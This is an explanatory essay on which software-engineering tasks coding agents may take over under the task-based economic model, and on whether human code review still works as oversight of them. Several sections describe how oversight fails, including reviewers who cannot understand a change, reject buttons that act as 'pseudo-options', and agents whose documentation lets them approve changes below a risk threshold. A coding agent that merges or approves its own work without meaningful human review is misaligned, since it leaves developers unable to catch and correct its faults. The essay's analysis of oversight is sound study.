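# Which software-engineering tasks AI agents will take over, by the task-based model of automation, and whether human code review can still oversee them

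## Software work, coding agents and code review

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, checking it and keeping it running. Since early 2025 a growing share of that work has gone to coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase (a program's source files), edit it, run tests and repeat until they finish the task or stop. Economists study shifts of this kind with the task-based model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. People still do most code review, the task of reading a proposed change before it goes into the product. If agents write the code, it matters a good deal whether human review still works as a check on it.

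### From request to release

For example, an online shop might want to let customers cancel an order within an hour of placing it. Someone writes down this requirement, usually in an issue tracker, a shared list where the team describes pieces of work and settles exactly what it wants. The next step is design, which includes deciding whether the refund goes back to the card or becomes store credit, and which part of the system determines when the hour is up. A developer then writes the code on a branch, a working copy that leaves the main version untouched, and adds tests, which are small programs that check, for instance, that a cancellation goes through after 59 minutes and fails after 61.

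The developer saves the work in commits, bundles of related changes that the team can later reverse. When the work looks finished, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main codebase. A colleague reads it and approves, questions or rejects it. The colleague might notice, for example, that a customer can still cancel an order after the parcel has left the warehouse, and so keep both the goods and the money. The developer fixes the problem, someone merges the change into the main codebase, and the team ships it in the next release, a packaged version with a number and a list of what is new. The feature then needs maintenance for as long as the shop keeps it.

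*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats the middle of this sequence as a hierarchy in which lines of code add up to files, files to commits, commits to pull requests, pull requests to projects, and projects to releases. In practice, developers return to earlier steps more than this suggests. They may reconsider the design after a test fails, or the requirements after a reviewer asks a question.

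Writing new code was a small part of the job even before agents arrived. In June and July 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Time Warp*, asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the past week. Developers already had AI autocomplete and chatbots by then. Coding new features took about 11% of their time, meetings and other communication about 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. In their ideal week, they would have spent 20% on coding and 15% on design. The survey covers one company, only 8% of those invited answered, and a security push at Microsoft may have distorted the results.

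Older figures point the same way. Meyer, Barr and colleagues, in *Today was a Good Day*, collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers. Russo and colleagues (2021), in *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home*, tabulate those developers' typical workday as 17% coding and 5% code review. The share of coding depends heavily on what counts as coding, though. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares several such surveys, cites one in which the share passes 60% when it includes related work such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). Agents debug and refactor too, so they can take on much more of a developer's work than a tool that only writes new features, which would have covered at most the 17% of the Microsoft workday spent coding.

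### Three kinds of coding tool

Autocomplete came before coding agents. GitHub, a platform where developers store and discuss code, launched Copilot in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next few lines as the developer typed. The developer accepted or ignored each suggestion and still put together every file.

From early 2025, several companies offered agents that work beside the developer. Demirer and colleagues call them synchronous agents. The developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the proposed edits, and decides what goes into the codebase. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex all work this way.

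An asynchronous agent works without a developer present. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request, then notifies the developer. In the cancellation example, all of this could happen before anyone looked at the code.

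The three kinds of tool differ in how far along the production line they reach. In simplified form, the scheme of Demirer and colleagues looks like this:

| Tool | Code and files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Developer writes, with suggestions | Developer | Developer |
| Agent beside the developer | Agent writes, developer checks | Developer, with help from the agent | Developer |
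| Agent working alone | Agent | Agent; a person normally reviews before the merge | Developer |

The last two rows overlap, because Claude Code and Codex can run in either mode. Which mode applies often depends on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely he or she follows it. The difference matters a lot for review, because a developer who follows an agent through a task sees which approaches it tried and dropped. A finished pull request shows only the result and whatever description came with it.

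Developers vary widely in how closely they supervise coding agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects and divided the supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing things by hand, and updating the standing instructions that the agent reuses. Effort at one stage can change how much work the others require. Developers also disagree about how much review to keep. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports that Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, still reviews every line, and that Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, begs people never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. Another developer quoted there says "most code I don't read", and instead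 watches the agent's output stream by and looks at key parts.

### What code review is for

Formal code review goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan set out a procedure for inspections, which were long meetings where a group went through a program line by line. Inspections found defects but were slow and hard to schedule. Most organisations have since moved to a lighter practice, in which one or two colleagues read a change in a software tool when it suits them and leave comments. The two best-known studies of this lighter practice, at Microsoft and Google, predate coding agents.

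Developers say they review code mainly to find defects. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed 17 developers at work at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers there, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% were about improvements such as readability or removing unused code. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, like a wrong condition in an "if" statement, and just five of the 570 comments concerned security.

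A tally of review comments can't show what reviewers missed. There may have been few serious faults to find, but the interviews suggest that reviewers overlooked some. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which somebody commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

Reviewers also check intent, meaning whether the change does what the team wanted and for a good reason. Tests offer limited help here because they usually come from the same understanding of the task as the code. Even if all the tests for the cancellation feature pass, it may take a person who knows that the warehouse packs orders within ten minutes to see that a one-hour cancellation window is a bad idea. The Microsoft developers described this as the hard part of the job, and the clearest difficulty in their interviews was working out what a change was for and what it affected.

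*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports an interview with the early Google employee who introduced review there. The employee said the main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary. Review was also meant to ensure that more than one person knew each piece of code, so that the knowledge stayed when someone left. Google's logs give some evidence that review spread knowledge in this way. The number of files a developer had edited or reviewed was clearly larger than the number he or she had edited, so developers were at least looking at code they had not written. The logs don't show whether they remembered it.

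The remaining purpose of code review is to assign responsibility. Developers at Google typically needed approval from at least one reviewer before merging a change, which put a second name beside the author's. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) describes review as a long-standing way to spread responsibility across a team, and notes that tools cannot bear responsibility. But Farrag and Saber (2026) argue in *Where Accountability Lives* that an approval records that someone with authority performed an action, not what that person understood. They also compared the terms of service of AI coding tools with the product documentation. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that can do the evaluation and record the result as an approval.

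Conditions for code review at Google were favourable. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed the whole review process in under four hours. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, according to the review tool's logs. All 44 developers who answered a survey considered review at Google valuable, though only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug.

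### When review counts as oversight

Oversight of a coding agent means people's ability to understand what the agent has done, detect what is wrong, and stop or correct it. A team can hold reviews every day and still lack this ability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which draws on computer science, law, psychology and philosophy, sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. The person must have the power to change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation to see a risk and what would reduce it, be able to decide on an action and carry it through, and want to reduce the risk.

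Carried over to pull requests, this gives a practical test. Review counts as oversight only if the reviewer:

- can understand the change;
- has time to examine it;
- would notice the faults that matter;
- can block it.

The test assumes that reviewers have good intentions. This may make review look more reliable than it is, since a reviewer with a deadline may prefer not to find anything. The test also separates understanding a change from noticing its faults, because a reviewer can do the first without the second. For example, a reviewer can follow every line of the order cancellation code without thinking of parcels that have already shipped.

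How well reviewers understand a change depends largely on whether they already know the code. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. They also said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. A team in which nobody has recently written or read much of the code would therefore lose the ability to find serious defects before it lost the ability to comment on style.

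Oversight takes attention as well as hours. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. The size of a code change also matters. Sadowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes got larger, and Google strongly encouraged its developers to keep changes small.

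The power to block a change looks like the easiest part of oversight to secure, because a software setting can enforce it, but practice has never been uniform. Google's system normally required approval before a change could go in, while CodeFlow, Microsoft's review tool, let authors submit changes without it. Farrag and Saber read the documentation of four coding agents and found three different positions on who may merge an agent's work. Two of the tools require some action by a person, Cursor's documentation describes an agent that can approve changes below a risk threshold set in advance, and the fourth tool only advises a check. Even where reviewers can formally block a change, that power may have little effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that seem to give a person influence but make no real difference, and a reject button comes close to being one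 if the reviewer has no grounds for using it.

By this standard, much of the code review done before agents would have scored poorly, at least on noticing faults. But teams could fall back on the author, a person who had worked through the problem, could answer questions about it and would probably be around when something broke. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, says that AI-written pull requests undermine the assumption that identifiable people can understand, explain and maintain each change. When an agent has worked alone, perhaps nobody understands the change unless the reviewer does.

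So we need to find out which engineering tasks agents will take over, and whether the tasks left to people, above all review, still pass the test. The task-based model makes definite predictions about the first question.

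## How the task-based model divides work between people and machines

The real wages of less-educated Americans have stagnated or fallen over the past several decades. Older economic models don't fit this record well, as Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) explain in *Tasks at work*. Those models treated most new technology as something that makes workers more productive. In the standard versions, an invention that helps skilled workers also raises the real wages of unskilled workers, even as it widens the wage gap between them.

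The task-based model starts from a list of the tasks that must be done before a product reaches a customer. For a phone, these include designing it, making the battery and camera, assembling the parts, advertising it and delivering it. A new technology matters because it changes who or what does each task. Joseph Zeira published an early model of this type in 1998, in which the economy grew by shifting tasks from labour to capital (machines, buildings and software). *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) added the invention of new tasks for people, which shifts work back towards labour. The equations below follow the simpler version that *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) used to interpret changes in US employment, but leave out two terms for technology that makes all labour or all capital more productive.

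### Tasks on a line

Each task has a position, z, on a line that runs from N−1 to N, so the line always has length 1. The further along the line a task lies, the greater people's advantage over machines. Either machines or people can do the tasks up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. Automation moves I to the right. Inventing a new task moves N to the right and, because the line keeps its length, the oldest task drops off the left end, as punching code onto cards did in programming.

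For the order-cancellation feature, running the tests might lie near the left end and writing the code somewhere in the middle, while deciding whether customers should be able to cancel at all might lie near the right end. A coding agent counts as capital, as a welding robot does.

For the tasks that machines can do, this equation gives the amount of task z that gets done:

y(z) = a(z) × ℓ(z) + b(z) × k(z)

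Here ℓ(z) and k(z) are the labour and capital that a firm puts into the task, and a(z) and b(z) are the amounts of the task that one unit of labour and one unit of capital complete, respectively. Beyond I, machines can't do the task, so b(z) is zero and only the labour term remains. The plus sign reflects the strong assumption that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm can swap one for the other at a fixed rate and never needs both.

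The tasks then combine into total output, Y:

Y = [ ∫ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz ]^(σ/(σ−1)), with the integral running from N−1 to N

The integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another. Near 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle. At 1, when the price of a task halves, a firm uses twice as much of it and spends the same as before. (The formula divides by zero at exactly 1, so economists use its limit.) Acemoglu and colleagues assume a value between 0 and 1, and use 0.5 in their calculations. At such values, having more of one task makes the others more valuable, and the scarcest tasks limit output.

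Firms choose the cheaper way to do each task. If W is the wage and R is the price of using a unit of capital, a unit of task z costs W/a(z) with labour and R/b(z) with capital. Suppose machines are cheaper for every task they can do. People then do exactly the tasks between I and N, and the weight of those tasks in production is the labour task content, Γ:

Γ(I,N) = P / (P + M)

P = ∫ a(z)^(σ−1) dz, over people's tasks, from I to N

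M = ∫ b(z)^(σ−1) dz, over machines' tasks, from N−1 to I

Labour's share of value added, s, follows from Γ and the two prices. Value added is the value of what a firm or economy produces, minus the cost of the materials and services it buys.

s = 1 / [ 1 + ((1−Γ)/Γ) × (R/W)^(1−σ) ]

The formula separates the effect of coding agents becoming cheaper from the effect of their becoming able to do more tasks. If an agent becomes cheaper at work it already does, R falls and Γ stays the same. With σ below 1, labour's share then rises, because firms spend a smaller part of their money on the machines' tasks. If the agent becomes able to do a further task, Γ falls and labour's share falls with it. At σ = 1, the price term drops out, every task has the same weight, and labour's share is N−I, the fraction of tasks that people still do.

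### The displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects

The wage bill is the wage, W, times the amount of labour, L. It also equals labour's share times value added:

W × L = s × Y

For small changes, the growth rate of the wage bill is the growth rate of value added plus the growth rate of labour's share. Automation raises value added but lowers labour's share.

The displacement effect is the fall in labour's share when capital takes over tasks that people did. At σ = 1, automating another hundredth of the line lowers labour's share by 0.01. At lower values of σ, the newly automated tasks become cheaper and account for less of total spending, which offsets some of labour's loss. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) shows that labour's share still falls in the firm or industry that automates, whatever the elasticity. Restrepo finds the direction harder to establish for a whole economy, where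 wages adjust and activity moves between industries.

The productivity effect works through Y. Firms automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost, so the same people and machines can now produce more, and the larger output requires more of the tasks that people still do. At σ = 1, with fixed amounts of labour and capital, moving I slightly to the right raises output at this rate:

growth of Y per unit of I = ln [ (W/a(I)) / (R/b(I)) ]

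This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of what the task at the frontier costs with a person to what it costs with a machine. If the two costs are equal, the logarithm is zero and automation adds nothing to output.

New tasks raise N, which increases labour's share. This increase is called the reinstatement effect. New tasks also raise output, since firms adopt them only when they are worth more than they cost. Because both changes favour workers, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that new tasks always raise demand for labour. They also conclude that automation always lowers labour's share but may raise or lower demand for labour.

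In the 2018 version, inventors choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones. Automation makes it cheaper to produce things with labour, so inventors have less reason to automate further and more reason to create new tasks for people. Under some conditions, I and N then advance together, and the range of tasks people do settles at a stable size. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing every task.

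### A worked example

If σ = 1, N = 1 and machines do the first fifth of the tasks (I = 0.2), people receive 0.8 of value added. With value added of 100, the wage bill is 80. If machines then take over the tasks up to I = 0.6, labour's share falls to 0.4. The wage bill halves to 40 if value added stays at 100, and exceeds 80 only if value added more than doubles.

If new tasks raise N to 1.1, the line runs from 0.1 to 1.1, and people do the half above 0.6. Value added then needs to grow only 1.6-fold to bring the wage bill back to 80.

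| Situation | I | N | Labour's share | Value added that gives a wage bill of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 100 |
| More automation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 200 |
| More automation and some new tasks | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 160 |

The new tasks restore only a quarter of the share that workers lost to automation. To restore all of it, N would have to reach 1.4, so that there was as much new work as machines have taken over. Even if the wage bill stayed the same, there could be half as many developers, each earning twice as much.

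Whether a single industry's value added doubles depends a lot on its customers. Suppose automation halves the cost of producing software, and competition makes producers pass the whole saving on to buyers. If buyers then purchase twice as much software, they spend the same amount as before and the industry's wage bill falls by half. They would have to buy four times as much to keep the wage bill unchanged.

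Restrepo expects firms that automate to sell more, and often to employ more people, because they become more competitive. A software company that adopts agents and then hires developers may be taking work from rivals that lose as many developers as it adds, so its growth is a poor guide to employment across the industry.

### So-so technologies

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the name "so-so technologies" for automation that is good enough to replace people but saves little money. Its displacement effect is as large as that of a much better machine, but its productivity effect is close to zero. Savings may be small because the machine is mediocre, or because people were already doing the task well and cheaply.

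In the example above, automating another hundredth of the tasks at I = 0.2 cuts labour's share from 0.8 to 0.79, a fall of about 1.25%. At the break-even point, output grows by as much, which requires a person to cost about three and a half times as much as a machine on that task. If the machine instead costs 90% of what a person does, firms will still adopt it, but output rises by only about 0.1%. The break-even cost ratio rises as more tasks are automated. At I = 0.6, labour's share of value added is only 0.4, so automating another hundredth of the tasks cuts it by 2.5%, and a person has to cost about twelve times as much as the machine.

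An agent's price may therefore be a poor measure of how much it saves. If an agent writes a change for a dollar and a developer then needs an hour to confirm that the change is correct, most of the cost of getting usable code remains. Coding agents could be so-so for some kinds of work even when their output is good, because checking it is expensive.

These break-even figures assume a fixed amount of capital. In their 2025 version, Acemoglu and colleagues instead assume that firms can buy as much capital as they like at a constant price. With competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), automation then necessarily raises the average wage. Firms keep adding machines, and the gains go to labour, the input they can't buy more of at a constant price.

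An average can rise while one group loses heavily, though, and software developers are one group among many. The 2025 version has several types of worker and gives a short formula for each group's wage, where λ plays the role of σ:

growth of the group's wage = (1/λ) × (growth of output − share of the group's tasks that machines take)

If λ is 0.5 and output grows by 1%, the wage of a group that loses 5% of its tasks falls by about 8%. In practice, displaced workers compete for other people's tasks, which spreads part of the loss to them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a ripple effect.

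They also estimate how large such effects might be in the United States. In one simulation, machines take over enough tasks from workers with a college degree but no postgraduate degree to raise the economy's productivity by 1%. Those workers' wages fall by about 28% on average, while the wages of people who did not finish high school rise by about 8%. If the college graduates instead become better at tasks they keep, raising productivity by the same 1%, their wages fall by only about 3%. Their wages still fall because tasks are complements in the simulation, so when the group produces more, the price of its output drops and most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

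Autocomplete resembles this milder case because the developer still writes the program, only faster. An agent that works alone is closer to automation. Both simulations use approximations that hold for small changes, so they are at best a rough guide to a technology that takes over much of an occupation's work within two or three years.

### The record in the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured displacement and reinstatement using the change in each industry's labour share, after removing the part that wages and capital prices could explain. They counted a remaining fall as displacement and a remaining rise as reinstatement. If an industry automates old tasks and creates new ones at the same time, this method captures only the difference between the two effects, so it probably understates both.

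On this measure, employment grew more slowly over the three decades before 2019 than in earlier decades, partly because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing. Reinstatement and productivity growth also weakened, so the new work and productivity gains that might have made up for the displacement were smaller.

The 2025 chapter looks at workers instead of industries. It divides the US workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the US, and follows them from 1980 to 2016. In groups that lost 10% of their tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. In groups whose work grew by 10% through new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5% and hours per person rose by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the changes in relative wages between groups.

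That is an impressive fit, but other results in the same chapter should lower confidence in it. Americans became much better educated over the period, which by itself should have lowered graduates' relative wages. Those wages didn't fall, so demand for graduates must have risen a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that automation explains about 14.5% of these shifts in demand and new tasks about 2%, leaving roughly 82% unexplained.

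The estimated effect on employment is also larger than the theory predicts. With the usual elasticities, a 1% fall in demand for a group's labour should reduce its hours by at most 0.5%, but the estimates centre on 1.4%. The chapter suggests that the assumption of perfectly competitive labour markets may explain both puzzles. Setting the frontier at I = 0.6, or at any other position, is therefore a good way to reason about the direction of a change but a weak basis for forecasting how many developers will have jobs.

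Acemoglu and colleagues list programming with radiology, design and management consulting among the occupations where new tasks have created employment over the past six decades. They justify their treatment of machines partly by noting that a robot or a computer-controlled machine tool can work with little human involvement, while people still program and maintain it as separate tasks. Coding agents automate programming, one of the tasks that earlier automation created. The chapter leaves open how far AI will automate work and whether it will create new tasks for people.

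### What the model assumes about tasks

The model treats each task as a separate term in the formula for Y, which omits the order of the work and the cost of passing it from one step to the next. In the cancellation example, the code depends on the design and the tests depend on the code, so an agent that makes one step cheaper may make the next one slower or harder. Some newer models drop the assumption that tasks are separate and let firms choose which steps to join together.

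The model also fixes the boundaries between tasks in advance, so technology can move I and N but not those boundaries. Restrepo defends perfect substitution for "narrowly defined tasks", such as welding car parts or receiving and dispatching sales orders. Software tasks have no such natural boundaries. A developer can ask an agent to write one function or to build the whole cancellation feature, and the larger request also gives the agent decisions about refunds and deadlines that used to be made during design.

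The model also assumes that an automated task needs no human checking, so the output counts in full as soon as the machine produces it. Both the 2023 review and the 2025 chapter acknowledge that this is a simplification. Restrepo mentions software that replaces clerks but needs engineers to maintain it, and says the model can allow for such cases. Acemoglu and colleagues say all the conclusions still hold if machines need operators, provided the operators' share of the task is small.

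That condition is plausible for a welding robot but doubtful for a coding agent. Even before agents, the Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed spent nearly half as much time reviewing code as coding new features. If agents take over the writing and people still read every change, the work of the "operators" is a large part of what remains. The model could place review on the line as a separate task beyond I, but a(z), the amount of a task that one worker completes, depends only on the task. Reviewing a change would then take the same effort whether it came from a colleague who can answer questions or from an agent.

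For the same reason, skill in one task does not depend on doing another in the model. Because a(z) stays the same when a developer stops writing code, he or she would review it just as well after five years without writing any. The programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's survey would probably disagree, since they valued reviewers who already knew the files.

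## Which engineering tasks the model gives to agents

In the task-based model, firms automate any task that a machine can do more cheaply than a worker. The model does not list these tasks, because they depend on what machines can do and at what cost, which has to come from outside the model. For coding agents, both change every few months.

Acemoglu sorts tasks by whether they have an objective measure of success that a machine can learn from. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result.

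### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu's distinction comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which estimates how much AI will add to productivity over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% on tasks that make up 3% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 0.6%. Using the estimates available at the time, Acemoglu calculated a gain of at most 0.66% over the decade.

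He thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and a machine has no objective measure of the outcome to learn from.

An objective measure matters because companies train their models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can run the tests and count the failures automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

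Many engineering tasks have one part that is easy for agents to learn and another that is hard. In the cancellation feature, tests can show whether the shop enforces the one-hour limit, but not whether an hour is the right limit. Sales and complaints might give some idea after a few months, but they would also depend on prices, delivery times and the season. We should therefore expect agents to get good at building such a feature well before they get good at specifying it.

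### The cost to automate and the cost to check

Catalini and colleagues give each task i two costs. The cost to automate it is:

c_A(i) = H(i) / [ K_C × (A + K_IP) ]

H(i) is the task's information entropy, roughly the number of hard-to-measure things that a good solution depends on. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is a firm's private knowledge, such as its records of past work. Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating every task.

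The cost to check the result is:

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is the wage of the person checking, S is that person's experience, and t(i) is the feedback latency, the time it takes to find out whether the result is good. A compiler (the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) reports an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to succeed or fail. Latency counts as a cost even when nobody is checking, because someone is responsible for an undetected mistake until it shows.

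An expert can often foresee how something will turn out, which shortens the wait for a result, but experts also charge more. If a reviewer with twice the experience takes half as long but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

In this model, firms automate a task when c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. A check is affordable when c_H is below B, the most that a firm would pay to have the task checked. These two limits give the following measures:

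m_A = the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate

m_H = the share of tasks that people can afford to check

Δm = m_A − m_H

Catalini and colleagues call Δm the measurability gap. The same limits also divide all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

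The gap between m_A and m_H can be small even when a lot of work is in the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose a job has ten equal tasks. Agents can do seven of them more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check six, but only four are in both groups. Then m_A is 0.7, m_H is 0.6 and the gap is 0.1. But people can't afford to check three of the seven tasks that agents take over, which make up 0.3 of the job. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the 0.3 as what drives the risk.

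More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top row, and enough of it raises m_A to 1. It does not change c_H, which depends on people's experience and on how soon mistakes become apparent. Firms can lower c_H through measures such as monitoring that exposes faults sooner.

The formula for c_H fits code review only loosely because it has no term for the size or clarity of the work. It treats a change of 2,000 lines as no harder to check than a change of 20 lines if their faults would take equally long to surface, even though reading takes up much of a reviewer's time. The formula is better at explaining why some faults are hard to rule out even in a short change.

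For most coding, Acemoglu's distinction and the four zones lead to the same predictions, because a good set of tests both trains the agent and checks its work. The predictions differ for work that has no objective measure of success. Acemoglu expects smaller gains from AI there, which would give firms less reason to automate it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate it anyway once agents are cheap enough, without properly checking the results. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, which explains their work to managers, Murray says this already happens with AI-written code that nobody has time to audit.

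### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest figures, published in November, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

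Forecasts of these figures go out of date quickly. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative, although the 95% confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

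The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference in speed between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

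Multiplying a task's length by a given factor does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of length. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. This makes the early progress somewhat less impressive, but all the growth in task length since March 2025 has been in the harder range.

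An agent with a long time horizon cannot necessarily take over a developer's tasks of that length. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can mark, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Even so, newer models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on these tasks within a year. Agents seem to improve later on hard-to-learn tasks, so Acemoglu's distinction may be a better guide to when agents will be able to do a task than to what they will never do.

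Agents also do worse on work from real jobs. OpenAI found that its models performed worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on internal work with estimates based on METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This internal work was research, which is messier than building most product features, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary software.

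### From capability to cost

The task-based model needs a cost, and a success rate is only part of one. Suppose an agent charges p for each attempt, a person spends v on checking it, and an attempt succeeds with probability q. If a failed attempt means starting again, the average cost of a correct result is:

(p + v) / q

The agent is cheaper if this is less than h, the cost of having a developer do the task, that is, if v is less than q × h − p.

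Suppose a task takes a developer eight hours at $100 an hour, and an agent costs $10 an attempt. If the agent succeeds half the time, it saves money as long as each check takes less than 3.9 hours. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the limit rises to 6.3 hours. Making the agent free would add only six minutes to either limit. At these prices, whether the agent saves money depends mainly on how often it succeeds and how long each check takes.

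The calculation overstates the case for using the agent, because it assumes that the checker never makes a mistake and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. It also shows why a firm might skip the check, since it would then pay only $10 for each result. But half of those results would be wrong, and the firm wouldn't know which ones.

Developers seem to make a rough version of this comparison. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half also did so to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which the model doesn't account for.

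### Ten engineering tasks

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how independently agents worked in eleven activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, and for documentation, 51% did. The shares were lowest for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%).

This is roughly the order that Acemoglu's distinction suggests, though documentation fits it badly. There is no test for whether an explanation is clear. Models probably learned to write documentation by imitating what people had written, and the distinction doesn't account for learning by imitation.

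A bigger problem for the task-based model is that the type of activity explained only about 2% of the variation in autonomy in the survey, while differences between developers explained about 28%. In the model, firms that face the same prices make the same choice about a task. However, the survey relied on self-reports from developers who volunteered to take part. Autonomy also differs from automation, since a developer can watch closely while an agent writes every line.

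Records of assigned work are less subjective. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, examined about 17 million work tickets from 500 firms. They classified types of tasks as exposed to AI if they relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. These included refactoring and user-interface changes, but not security or administrative work. When firms adopted AI tools, the share of tickets that developers finished within ten days improved more for exposed tasks than for others.

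Exposed tasks made up 54% of a developer's monthly tickets before adoption, and that share rose by one percentage point afterwards, so developers received slightly more coding work instead of moving on to planning and design. But the study covers Copilot and Cursor as interactive tools, and its tickets record which developer was responsible, not whether a person or a machine wrote the code. It shows what happens when developers get faster at tasks they keep, and provides little evidence about agents that take those tasks over.

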